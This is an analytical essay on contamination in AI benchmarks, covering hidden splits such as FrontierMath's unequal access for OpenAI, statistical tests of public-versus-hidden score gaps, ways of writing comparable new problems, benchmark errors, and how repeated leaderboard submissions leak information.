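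Soft contamination can be direct or distributional. Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A reworded MBPP problem counts as direct, because nobody could have reworded a problem they hadn't seen. But programmers would still have written their own functions to flatten a list, so even a hidden problem can have a duplicate in the training data because two people thought of the same exercise. Angulo and colleagues therefore seem right to list soft contamination under the distributional type, at least when nobody copied the benchmark.

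To test whether outsiders could apply the scheme, two people who had not helped design it independently read evaluation reports and recorded how fully each one dealt with the five types and three other matters. Their agreement on 29 documents was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one of the coders repeated five documents, their two sets of answers agreed at 0.84.

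The zeros for derivative and distributional contamination are less serious than they look. The coders agreed on 79 percent of the documents, almost always because the document did not mention the subject. Two people who each answered "absent" at random 88 percent of the time would agree about as often. The result for acquired contamination is more worrying, because the coders agreed on only 55 percent of documents, and most of the disagreements left after a clarification were about whether the type applied. Angulo and colleagues have since written stricter rules but have not yet tested them. The coders also judged what documents disclosed, so the study does not show whether people would assign actual cases of contamination to the same types.

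## Hidden splits in working benchmarks

The maintainers of a working benchmark rarely know what commercial models trained on. FrontierMath shows how hard it is to interpret a hidden split even with unusually good information. Epoch AI has said exactly which problems OpenAI can see, and has published several OpenAI models' scores on those problems and on the ones OpenAI can't see.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

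OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's consent to do so. OpenAI consented shortly before 20 December, when it presented its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25 percent. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of them. Epoch explained this in January 2025, after critics raised the matter publicly.

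Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have insisted on telling them.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics answered that nobody outside OpenAI could check this, and that access to the problems was a concern even without training. A developer who can run the problems at will can test many versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the 25 percent score was genuine, but said that Epoch could not vouch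 for the score until it had tested the model on problems new to OpenAI.

That test was not yet possible because Epoch was still finalising a hidden set of 50 problems. It presumably had to pick them from problems whose solutions it had not yet delivered, rather than at random from all 300. If so, the hidden problems may differ from the others in difficulty.

OpenAI's own score can't replace a score on the accessible problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI ran its o3 tests without Epoch, possibly on an earlier version with 180 problems, while Epoch tests models on 290. OpenAI's results could also differ from Epoch's because it may have used better supporting software or more computation.

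### What OpenAI can read

FrontierMath has two parts, Tiers 1–3 and the harder Tier 4, which OpenAI commissioned later. The table shows the benchmark as it stood until June 2026 and leaves out 12 problems that Epoch has published as samples.

| Part | Problems | OpenAI has statement and solution | OpenAI has statement only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
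| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

In Tiers 1–3, Epoch withholds only solutions, so OpenAI could still work out the 53 answers itself. In Tier 4, Epoch withholds 20 problems entirely, but testing an OpenAI model still exposes them to the company. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the text of all 20 problems, though not the solutions, had passed through OpenAI's systems by the time GPT-5.4 appeared. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security, which is possible only with an open model.

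All these problems are hidden from every other developer, so the ones OpenAI can access act as a public split only for its own models. Models from Google, Anthropic or xAI could therefore serve as reference models.

### OpenAI's models on Tier 4

Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 accessible Tier 4 problems and 10 of the 20 withheld ones, and concluded there was no evidence of overfitting. The table adds results for an earlier and a later model. The last column gives the p-value for the difference in solve rate between the accessible and withheld problems.

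| Model | Accessible problems solved | Withheld problems solved | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (in either of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11 percent) | 5 of 20 (25 percent) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 of 28 (18 percent) | 10 of 20 (50 percent) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 28 (25 percent) | 11 of 20 (55 percent) | 0.07 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better than the usual formula for standard errors. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems. If the two parts were equally hard and access made no difference, those 15 would be spread over the 48 at random, and the probability that exactly x of them fall among the 28 accessible problems would be

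P(x) = C(28, x) × C(20, 15 − x) / C(48, 15),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance of five or fewer is 0.020. On the other side, 13 or more would be at least as unlikely a result as five, and has a chance of 0.007. Together these make 0.027.

Epoch's conclusion is literally correct, since overfitting should raise the score on the accessible problems and GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on them. But chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The more likely explanation is that the withheld problems were easier, in which case the comparison could fail to show a real advantage from access. Suppose that if OpenAI had never seen any of the problems, GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved the same ten withheld problems but only two of the accessible ones. Access would then have added three problems, or 11 points on the accessible part, and the published scores would be the same.

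All three models did better on the withheld problems, but these results are not independent evidence, because the models come from one developer and tend to solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 Tier 4 problems that any model had solved before its run.

Faulty problems may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026. If the accessible part had more than its share of these problems, it would have looked harder than it was.

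### GPT-5.4 Pro on the easier tiers

In Tiers 1–3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the accessible problems. Epoch AI reported that it solved 52 percent of the 237 accessible problems and 42 percent of the 53 with withheld solutions, and that the difference was not significant. The margin of error on this 10-point gap is about 15 points, so the data are compatible with access giving an advantage of 25 points or no advantage.

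Epoch can detect only large gaps because just 53 solutions are withheld. The smallest gap it could detect with 80 percent power is about 21 points, and even unlimited accessible problems would lower this only to 19. If a model could solve half of the problems unaided and had memorised the answers to a fifth of the accessible ones, its score on the accessible problems would be 10 points too high, but a test of this size would find a significant gap only about one time in four.

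If access gave GPT-5.4 Pro a large advantage throughout the benchmark, and the parts were equally hard, it should also have done better on the accessible problems in Tier 4. Instead, it did 30 points worse on them. Uneven difficulty, combined with either chance or a modest advantage from access, could explain both results.

### Reference models for FrontierMath

Results from other developers' models would show whether the withheld Tier 4 problems were easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* compares GPT-5 Pro with Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy on the same 48 problems, but gives separate results for accessible and withheld problems only for GPT-5 Pro.

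One such model would not be enough. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine Tier 4 problems, or 19 percent. If six of the nine were withheld problems, the same proportion as for GPT-5.2 Pro, that would fit the idea that the withheld problems were easier, but the evidence would be weak (p = 0.14). Epoch could get a better estimate by averaging the results of many models from other developers on each problem, using the results of tests it has already run.

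Newer results on Tier 4 will be less useful for detecting contamination, because as models approach full marks on both the held-out problems and the rest, their scores on the two can hardly differ. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch now calls Tier 4 saturated.

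### Random halves in Kaggle and MCP-Atlas

If Epoch had chosen its hidden questions at random, most of the doubt about their difficulty would not have arisen. Roelofs and colleagues found that public and private scores in Kaggle's contests agreed closely, which is reassuring about the practice of choosing models by their public scores. Their finding is weak evidence about contamination, because contestants see only their scores on the public part of the test data and not the correct answers, while a language model may have read both the questions and the answers.

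Scale AI randomly divided MCP-Atlas's tool-use tasks into a public half and a hidden half. The public half includes the tasks, the facts that a correct answer must contain, and a worked path to each solution, so a model that trained on it could score much higher on those tasks. Bandi and colleagues found that the gaps between scores on the two halves clustered by developer. OpenAI's six models had gaps of 7.0 to 9.6 points, compared with averages of about 5 for Google's and Anthropic's models and 3.8 for open models.

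All the models faced the same two halves, so luck in the division cannot easily explain why the developers differ. Contamination might explain it, but OpenAI released one of its six models here, o3 Pro, in June 2025, before Scale AI published the tasks. The gap for o3 Pro must also be at least 7.0 points, and training on the public half cannot have caused it. If o3 Pro serves as a reference model for the other five, the largest gap exceeds the expected one by at most 2.6 points, far less than the margin of error.

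OpenAI's models may instead be weak at something that the private half happens to require more often. Such a difference in skills between developers' models can produce a gap, just as an uneven mix of proof techniques can. For example, o3 Pro used no tools in 40 percent of its failed attempts, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If tasks that a model is likely to answer from memory were slightly more common in the private half, o3 Pro would lose more points there. Bandi and colleagues do not report how such tasks are distributed, so this is only one possibility.

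### A baseline from before publication

*GIM* measured the gap in each model's ability between the benchmark's public and hidden parts before publishing any of the problems. It tested and judged the models through services whose terms forbid training on the data. Any gap in those first tests must therefore come from the problems or from noise.

The two estimates of ability typically differed by 0.13 units, on a scale where the whole leaderboard spans about 3, and 95 percent of the differences were below about 0.45. These figures show how large a gap can be without contamination, a baseline that FrontierMath and MCP-Atlas lack. If a later model's estimated ability is 0.6 units higher on the public problems, that gap is larger than almost any found in clean models.

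*GIM* plans a slightly different rule. It will review any model whose two estimates differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. How well the rule works depends on how the standard error is calculated. The leaderboard gives most abilities a 95 percent margin of about ±0.05. If the standard errors for the two parts came from the same formula, the threshold would be about 0.12, and more than half of the clean configurations would exceed it. The observed spread of the clean differences is a safer basis for the threshold, because it includes every source of variation.

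The rule also flags differences in either direction. This makes sense as a check on the benchmark, since much better performance on the private split would point to a fault in the scoring or calibration. But only better performance on the public split suggests that a model has seen the problems.

### Hidden sets from different sources

SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark that Scale AI launched in 2025, has three sets of tasks. The public set contains 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. The commercial set contains 276 tasks from 18 private start-up codebases, so no web scraper could have collected them. Another 858 tasks, from 12 other open-source projects, are held back for later checks.

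At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 percent of the public tasks and 17.8 percent of the commercial ones. The gap of 4.9 points has a margin of error of about 5.4 points if the tasks are independent, but tasks from one codebase share its quirks, so the true margin is wider. A model's training data may also include documentation and online discussion of a popular open-source project, which will help with the public tasks even if the data doesn't include the fixes. The commercial set is therefore a poor control for contamination, though it is useful for estimating how a model will do on a company's own code. The tasks from other open-source projects would be a better control.

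ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. It later replaced its uneven splits with calibrated ones. The first version had 400 public evaluation puzzles and two hidden sets of 100. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, whose developers might see the puzzles during testing. The other hidden set is for contests in which models run without an internet connection. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 82.8 percent on the public puzzles and 75.7 percent on the semi-private ones. With far more computation, it scored 91.5 and 87.5 percent. Both gaps, of 7 ± 9 and 4 ± 7 points, could be due to chance, and nobody had matched the sets closely enough to interpret a larger gap.

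The makers of ARC-AGI-2 built public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, and used results from human testers to make them equally hard. This is a clear improvement, but it does not guarantee that the sets are equally hard for models, since difficulty for humans and for models can differ widely, as it did in *RIDE*. The sets are also small. If a model solves half of the puzzles, the margin of error on the gap between its scores on two sets is nearly 13 points, even if the sets are well matched.

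### Sorting problems by exposure

When a benchmark has no hidden split, researchers can sort its problems by whether a model could have seen the solutions. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) did this in *QEDBENCH* with 272 university-level proof problems from textbooks and examinations. They first reworded every problem, then had o3-deep-research, a model that searches the web, look for existing solutions. They told it to count only solutions to equivalent problems, not similar ones. It gave a confident answer for 214 problems, finding solutions online for 88 and none for 126.

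Experts graded five models' proofs of these problems. On problems with online solutions, the share of acceptable proofs was 1.1 percentage points higher, and the average score was 0.017 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither difference was significant. The margin of error on the first difference is between 6 and 13 points, depending on how often the models succeed and fail on the same problems, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

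The two groups may also differ in difficulty. People post solutions to well-known exercises, which are often the standard ones, and this would tend to favour the group with online solutions, but they may skip the easiest exercises. A failed search is also weak evidence that a model has not seen a solution, because training data can include books and pages that no longer appear in search results. Problems misplaced this way make the groups more alike and shrink the gap. One of the five solvers was o3-deep-research itself, which might have looked up some of the solutions, so separate results for each model would be more informative than the average.

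Dates are a more dependable way to sort problems, since a model cannot have trained on a contest that took place after its training ended. Truong and colleagues cite an example from Codeforces, a programming contest site, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none out of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard and exposure did not matter, the chance of so complete a separation would be about 1 in 90,000 by Fisher's test. Even a substantial difference in difficulty would be unlikely to produce it.

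Most comparisons by date are less clear, because contests vary in difficulty from year to year. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues used human contestants' scores to correct for this. They compared models on the 2024 AIME, whose problems had long been online, and the 2025 AIME, which they used as soon as it was released. They matched each score in one year to the score that placed contestants equally high in the other. For example, if 50 percent in 2025 placed a contestant as high as 60 percent did in 2024, a model that scored 50 percent on the 2025 contest should have scored about 60 percent on the 2024 one.

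Most models did 10 to 20 percent better on the 2024 problems than this correspondence predicts, and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, did nearly 60 percent better. Each year has only 30 problems, so for a model that solves half of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 points. QwQ's result is far outside that range, but the smaller excesses are unconvincing individually. They are also not independent, because all the models were tested on the same two contests. If the 2025 problems happened to be harder for models than for people, every model would show an excess, and the human correction cannot rule this out. However, QwQ's result is much harder to explain without contamination.

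### Trust in the keeper

Outsiders can seldom check a hidden split, so they have to trust the keeper's account of how it chose the problems, who has seen them and how it scored the answers. Truong and colleagues propose that benchmark makers keep the content private but publish the design, including studies of whether the test measures what it should.

Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college admission test, as their example to follow. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict later college grades for different groups of students, so outsiders can judge the test without seeing the questions. Truong and colleagues think AI benchmarks need even stricter secrecy, because a developer's servers can store all the questions, while a human candidate forgets most of them. They therefore advise replacing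 hidden problems regularly.

They also use economic theory to explain why secrecy helps. In one model they discuss, an employer judges workers on several tasks but does not reveal how much each task counts. Workers who dislike risk then spread their effort across the tasks instead of concentrating on the one that pays best. Similarly, a developer who does not know the test problems has more reason to improve the model in general.

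This argument assumes that all developers know equally little about the content. FrontierMath's problems were private, and Epoch published a good deal about the benchmark's design, but OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could read most of the content. Even if OpenAI never used that access, its competitors had no way of knowing. A keeper therefore has to keep the content private and also say who can see it and who paid for it, preferably before anyone contributes a problem or relies on a score. Truong and colleagues warn about keepers with commercial interests, but their distinction between content and design does not by itself cover unequal access.

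Few organizations that keep hidden splits are free of such interests. Meta's researchers made *GIM* and hold its private problems, and one of the models they rank is Meta's own Muse Spark. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, although Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over what it published. Truong and colleagues regard NIST's face recognition tests as the best example of testing by a trusted keeper. NIST has no commercial stake in the results, lets any company submit an algorithm, and often keeps the test data secret even after the evaluation ends.

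A keeper without public funding needs another source of money, because hidden problems are expensive to produce. Those in *GIM* took about 11 hours of work each, or roughly 9,000 hours in all. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes another arrangement that Epoch AI has since tried, for a collection of unsolved research problems. The problems are public, but Epoch charges a fee for the programs that check proposed solutions. It has committed to offering access uniformly and giving nobody exclusive rights. Developers who pay can still test many attempts against the checkers. But nobody has a solution to leak when the problems are published, so this collection does not need a hidden split to rule out memorised answers.

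## Finding comparable new problems

Benchmark makers who hold out a random sample of their problems don't need to find comparable ones later. Anyone without such a hidden split, or whose split has leaked, needs new problems that resemble the old ones. A new problem that is too similar to an old one can be solved with the same memorised solution, while one that is too different is of unknown relative difficulty.

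### One theorem and three analogues

In a popular training problem for mathematics competitions, students prove that among any 51 different whole numbers from 1 to 100, one divides another. They can write each number as a power of 2 times an odd number, so that 12 is 4 × 3 and 40 is 8 × 5. There are only 50 odd numbers below 100, so two of the 51 numbers must have the same odd part, and the smaller divides the larger.

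Suppose someone wants a new problem of the same kind for a hidden split, and tries these three.

- Among any 101 of the whole numbers from 1 to 200, one divides another.
- Among any 51 of the whole numbers from 2 to 101, one divides another.
- Among any 34 of the 50 odd numbers from 1 to 99, one divides another.

The version with 200 numbers is trivial for anyone who remembers the original, because the old proof works once 100 replaces 50. A model that had memorised that proof would do equally well on both problems, so the gap between public and hidden scores would not reveal the memorisation.

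The version that starts at 2 is false, though it looks just as harmless. None of the 51 numbers from 51 to 101 divides another, since even twice the smallest is 102. The writer could fix the problem by asking how many numbers one can choose so that none divides another (the answer is 51), but a model can guess that from small cases without a proof. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by someone who has helped select competition problems, reports that it is surprisingly hard to write creative problems whose answer is a number.

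The version with odd numbers is usable because it needs the same proof technique but can't be solved by reciting the old proof. Odd numbers have no powers of 2 to take out, so the solver has to take out powers of 3 instead. That leaves a number divisible by neither 2 nor 3. Only 33 such numbers are below 100, so two of the 34 chosen numbers must leave the same one.

Even so, the new problem's difficulty is uncertain. The number 51 in the original is a clue to the 50 odd numbers below 100, but there is no such obvious clue to 33. The new problem might therefore be harder than the original for someone who had seen neither, yet easy for someone who knew the original. If the theorem were obscure, reference models that had not seen the proof could settle this, but it is in so many books that any model strong enough to be informative has probably read the proof.

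### Two analogues from current research

The same difficulty arises with research mathematics. The First Proof project tests AI systems on results that mathematicians have proved but not published. One of the ten problems in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is a deliberate variation on a published theorem. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the smooth bands with surfaces made of flat triangles that may stretch or shrink in certain ways. He worded the problem so that no result in his paper would apply directly.

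Three of the four systems tested solved the new problem, all by translating Schwartz's published proof into the new setting. Two of them kept his labels for the parts of the figure without citing his paper. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but might take years without it. The original question had been open for almost 50 years. The difficulty of a close analogue can therefore depend almost entirely on whether the solver has read the solution to the original problem.

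Another problem in the batch also requires adapting a published argument, this time from groups to von Neumann algebras, which are certain families of infinite-dimensional operators. The problem's author expected a strong graduate student to need two or three weeks. None of the systems produced an acceptable proof, though two had a workable strategy. The two problems look similar, and only testing showed how differently the systems would perform on them.

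### Paying people to write problems

The most common way to get new problems is to pay for them. GSM1k cost about $150 for each problem kept, after more than a third of the drafts were thrown out. Harder mathematics costs more. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,141 questions collected between August and December 2025 with about $550,000 from the South Korean government, or roughly $480 a question, including review and translation. Contributors earned between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted question.

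The collection has three parts. Soohak-Mini holds 702 questions from high-school olympiad to early graduate level, and the Challenge set holds 340 at graduate and research level. The other 99 are drafts that the team rejected as contradictory or incomplete. They now test whether a model detects that a question has no proper answer.

Contributors said they could write questions for Soohak-Mini much faster than Challenge questions, which often took a day or more. A common method for Soohak-Mini was to remix a contest problem by keeping its central trick and changing the numbers, constraints or setting. A replica set needs this kind of problem. But strong models often solved the remixes quickly, because they knew more advanced mathematics than the high-school contestants such problems are meant for. Since the team paid more for questions that models failed to solve, contributors had reason to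 base their questions on research papers instead. Anyone commissioning a replica set should probably pay for closeness to the original and correctness, rather than difficulty.

Research papers are also becoming a poorer source of new problems. One contributor recalled that in another project, earlier in 2025, writers could sometimes turn a single paper into a hard, self-contained problem. As models got better at searching the literature, writers increasingly had to combine ideas from several specialised papers.

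The Challenge set would be awkward to replicate because its questions come from two sources with opposite selection rules. Questions written for Soohak were included only if several large open models failed them. Another 112 came from ScienceBench, a separate collection in which every problem had been solved by at least one model. A replica with a different mix of the two could differ in difficulty even if every question had a good match.

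To catch mistakes, two reviewers compared contributors' solutions with those of models, and the team corrected 87 questions. An outside organisation later checked a random sample and flagged about 5 percent of the questions, some because of misunderstandings. Son and colleagues take 5 percent as an upper limit on serious errors, but they did not have every question solved independently because most Challenge questions were too difficult for that. They also banned several contributors for submitting questions written by models.

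### Yearly contests

Competitions provide benchmark makers with free new problems, along with checked answers and results from human contestants. But the supply is small. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so collecting the 1,000 needed to detect a 5-point gap at 80 percent accuracy would take about 33 years. Contest problems also stay hidden only until the day of the contest, and their difficulty varies from year to year, so MathArena had to correct for contestants' scores.

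New contest problems often closely resemble old ones. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones, and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly in about 12 minutes. This similarity makes successive contests fairly comparable, but it also lets training on old contests help with new ones. A model's scores on an old contest and a new one can therefore be close even when there is a lot of contamination.

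### Unpublished results from researchers

Mathematicians regularly prove small results months before publishing them, and First Proof collects these results. For its second batch, it asked for problems that need a nonstandard idea and have a proof of at most eight pages, up from five in the first batch. The proof could not have appeared online or in any public forum. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problem with any AI system, except through a service that keeps no record of the exchange. They also agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026.

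Each author wrote a statement in advance about what was new in the argument, how the proof worked and how hard the problem was. These statements help match problems because the author cannot adjust them after seeing which problems the models solve. They also record the intended proof technique, which someone would otherwise have to work out from the solution.

In April, the authors tried their problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates after a model immediately reduced one to a known result and a model's search found a paper from which the other quickly followed. An expert also refereed each author's proof. The organisers then chose ten problems for the benchmark and a smaller set for public experiments, balancing fields of mathematics, regions of the world, and the authors' views of difficulty and novelty. Balancing by hand covers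 only these properties, but it makes sense with so few problems, since a random draw could easily put most of the hard ones in one set.

First Proof ran the tests itself, on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and on three programs by university teams that call commercial models. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026, Scientific American) gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten. The score is uncertain because a technical failure left this system without an answer to one problem, which its underlying model solved when tested alone.

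Seven of the advance statements say how long the problem took, or should take, a human. The table compares these times with the results.

| Problem | Human time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | 2 weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
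| Stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |
| Möbius bands | Possibly years, or fairly quick with the published proof | 3 of 4 |

The lattice problem took humans months of work but was not hard for models, while all four models failed on a result that took Larry Guth of MIT a few days of working time. Seven problems from seven fields are too few to estimate a correlation between human time and difficulty for models, but matching hidden problems to public ones by human time alone would carry considerable risk.

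The batch is also far too small to serve as a hidden split. If a model can solve half of such problems, its score on ten has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. A larger batch would need many more referees, because nobody can yet check such proofs automatically with enough confidence. The computing was cheap by comparison, at $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to attempt all ten problems and $4,799 for the most expensive system.

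Finding results that no AI system has seen is getting harder too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25 percent in August. Some of these authors may have used it only for help with their English. But a mathematician who asks a chatbot for help with a lemma has usually sent that lemma to a developer's server, so it is no longer certain to be unseen.

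### Problems drafted by models

A model can draft a thousand problems in an afternoon, but many may be unusable. When Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions for *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, one reviewing model accepted 12 percent of them and another accepted 36 percent. Without human checks, it is hard to say which reviewer was more accurate.

Models also reproduce their training data. The exercises GPT-3.5 wrote for CodeAlpaca, for example, included reworded HumanEval problems. A hidden split drafted by a model could likewise contain copies of public problems, and a model that had memorised the public ones would do well on both. The drafts might also suit models from the same developer, which would make the gap between those models' public and hidden scores look smaller than other developers'. Unless the makers run an open model on their own machines, the new problems start out on a company's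 servers.

Haimes and colleagues did not use language models to write their TruthfulQA replica because they feared bias, though they expected models to save a lot of time. A reasonable compromise is to have people write the problems and use models to look for mistakes, as the Soohak team did.

### Problems nobody has solved

An open problem has no answer that could leak. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 of the 652 open problems on a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a computer can check the result. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3 percent), and four other models solved none.

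Automatic checking removes the need for referees, but someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, Epoch AI reports that 50 of the translations already existed and an AI system wrote the other 18. These passed an initial review, though Epoch warns that they may contain errors. If the formal statement is wrong, a model can prove it without settling the conjecture. For its other collection of unsolved problems, Epoch avoids formal proofs by choosing questions whose solutions an ordinary program can check. In one, the solver must find a polynomial with a certain property, which is hard to do but easy to verify.

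Researchers can use either collection to measure what share of a fixed list of problems AI systems can solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls this a "denominator" for announcements of AI results, which usually leave out the failures. But neither collection would work as the hidden half of a comparison, because nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, and scores near zero cannot show a gap between the halves.

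Contamination is possible even with open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the solution to a supposedly open problem may already be in the literature, unnoticed. More often, the literature contains techniques that a model can combine, and combining them may be legitimate research. It can be hard to tell where a given solution falls between these extremes.

### Errors in FrontierMath

New problems also contain mistakes, and a hidden split tends to keep them longer because few people can read it. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in 2024, it had reviewers re-examine a random sample of problems, and they found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flagged problems, Epoch AI released a new version in June that addressed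 errors in 42 percent of the benchmark's problems.

In Tiers 1–3, Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed five. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed seven. Some of the corrections may have been minor, so the 5 and 42 percent figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt low error rates based on a single round of human checking, including Soohak's.

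Errors create a false gap if one split has more of them. Suppose a model solves a share a of the sound problems and never gets credit for a faulty one. If a share e₁ of the public problems and e₂ of the hidden ones are faulty, its public–hidden gap is

a(1 − e₁) − a(1 − e₂) = a(e₂ − e₁).

Suppose readers have reported enough mistakes to bring the share of faulty public problems down to 20 percent, while 42 percent of the hidden ones are still faulty. A clean model that solves 70 percent of sound problems and none of the faulty ones will then score 56 percent on the public split and 41 percent on the hidden one. None of this 15-point gap comes from memorisation. Subtracting a reference model's gap removes only part of it if the reference model is weaker. A reference model that solves 35 percent of sound problems has a gap of about 8 points, which leaves nearly 8 points that look like memorisation.

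Epoch's changelog gives only totals for each tier, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the faulty problems were ones OpenAI could read. In Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 accessible problems and 10 of the 20 withheld ones. If all 19 faulty problems were accessible, it would have solved 5 of 9 sound accessible problems and 10 of 20 withheld ones, and the withheld part would no longer look easier. If 14 were accessible and five withheld, the difference would still be large, at 5 of 14 against 10 of 15. Errors can therefore fully explain the higher score on withheld problems only if nearly all the faulty problems were accessible. Epoch could settle this by publishing the counts for each part.

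Models can also find errors in public benchmarks. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models and found that the official answer was wrong for 63 of 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). These errors can help detect contamination, because a model that gives the wrong official answer much more often than other wrong answers may have memorised it, unless people and models naturally make the same mistake.

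### Conditions that no longer exist

Some benchmarks depend on conditions that nobody can restore. Part of TruthfulQA, for example, was filtered using a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. When Haimes and colleagues tested two related models, both did significantly better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones. Filtering new questions with another model would not solve the problem, because different models make different mistakes, so the new questions would be hard for a different reason.

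First Proof's preliminary trials will have the same weakness, because they used commercial versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and nobody will be able to repeat the selection once the companies withdraw them. Soohak's filter should remain repeatable for longer, because it used open models such as gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and store. Benchmark makers who want others to be able to write a replica later should filter with open models and record the exact settings.

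A replica can also differ from the original benchmark because the facts have changed since the original was written. *NitiBench+* re-examined an earlier benchmark of Thai law, built by the same team on the statutes of 2024, and found that 2.3 percent of its citations were out of date two years later, including the one on the minimum age for marriage. The problem is much larger in older material, and 67 percent of the Supreme Court decisions examined in the paper cite law that has since changed. If a replica followed today's law while the original kept its old answer key, models that know the current law would do worse on the original, which could hide a real effect of memorisation. *NitiBench+* avoids this by attaching to each question the law in force on the day of the decision.

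### How a hidden split wears out

Every test of a commercial model sends the problems to its developer. The Soohak team told contributors not to paste questions into public chatbots and let only two reviewers see a question before its author had agreed to include it. But to test the leading closed models, the team had to send the questions to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An agreement that the company will keep no records reduces the risk, but is not always available. First Proof left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of its preliminary trials for this reason.

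Scores also give away information, even if the problems never leak. Take a hidden test of 500 true-or-false questions, and a developer who submits 100 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores close to 50 percent, but a few points above or below by luck. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, and then lets the sheets vote on each question. With k sheets and n questions, the expected score of the combined answers is about

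Φ( √(2k / (πn)) ),

which is 64 percent here. With 500 sheets it is 79 percent. The developer has learned nothing except which way the luck fell on these particular questions, and would still score 50 percent on new ones.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes protecting a leaderboard by announcing a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. Random answers rarely clear the margin, so submitting them reveals very little. With n test problems and k submissions, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k. For a few hundred problems this guarantee is too loose to be of much use, but the rule still limits what a developer can learn.

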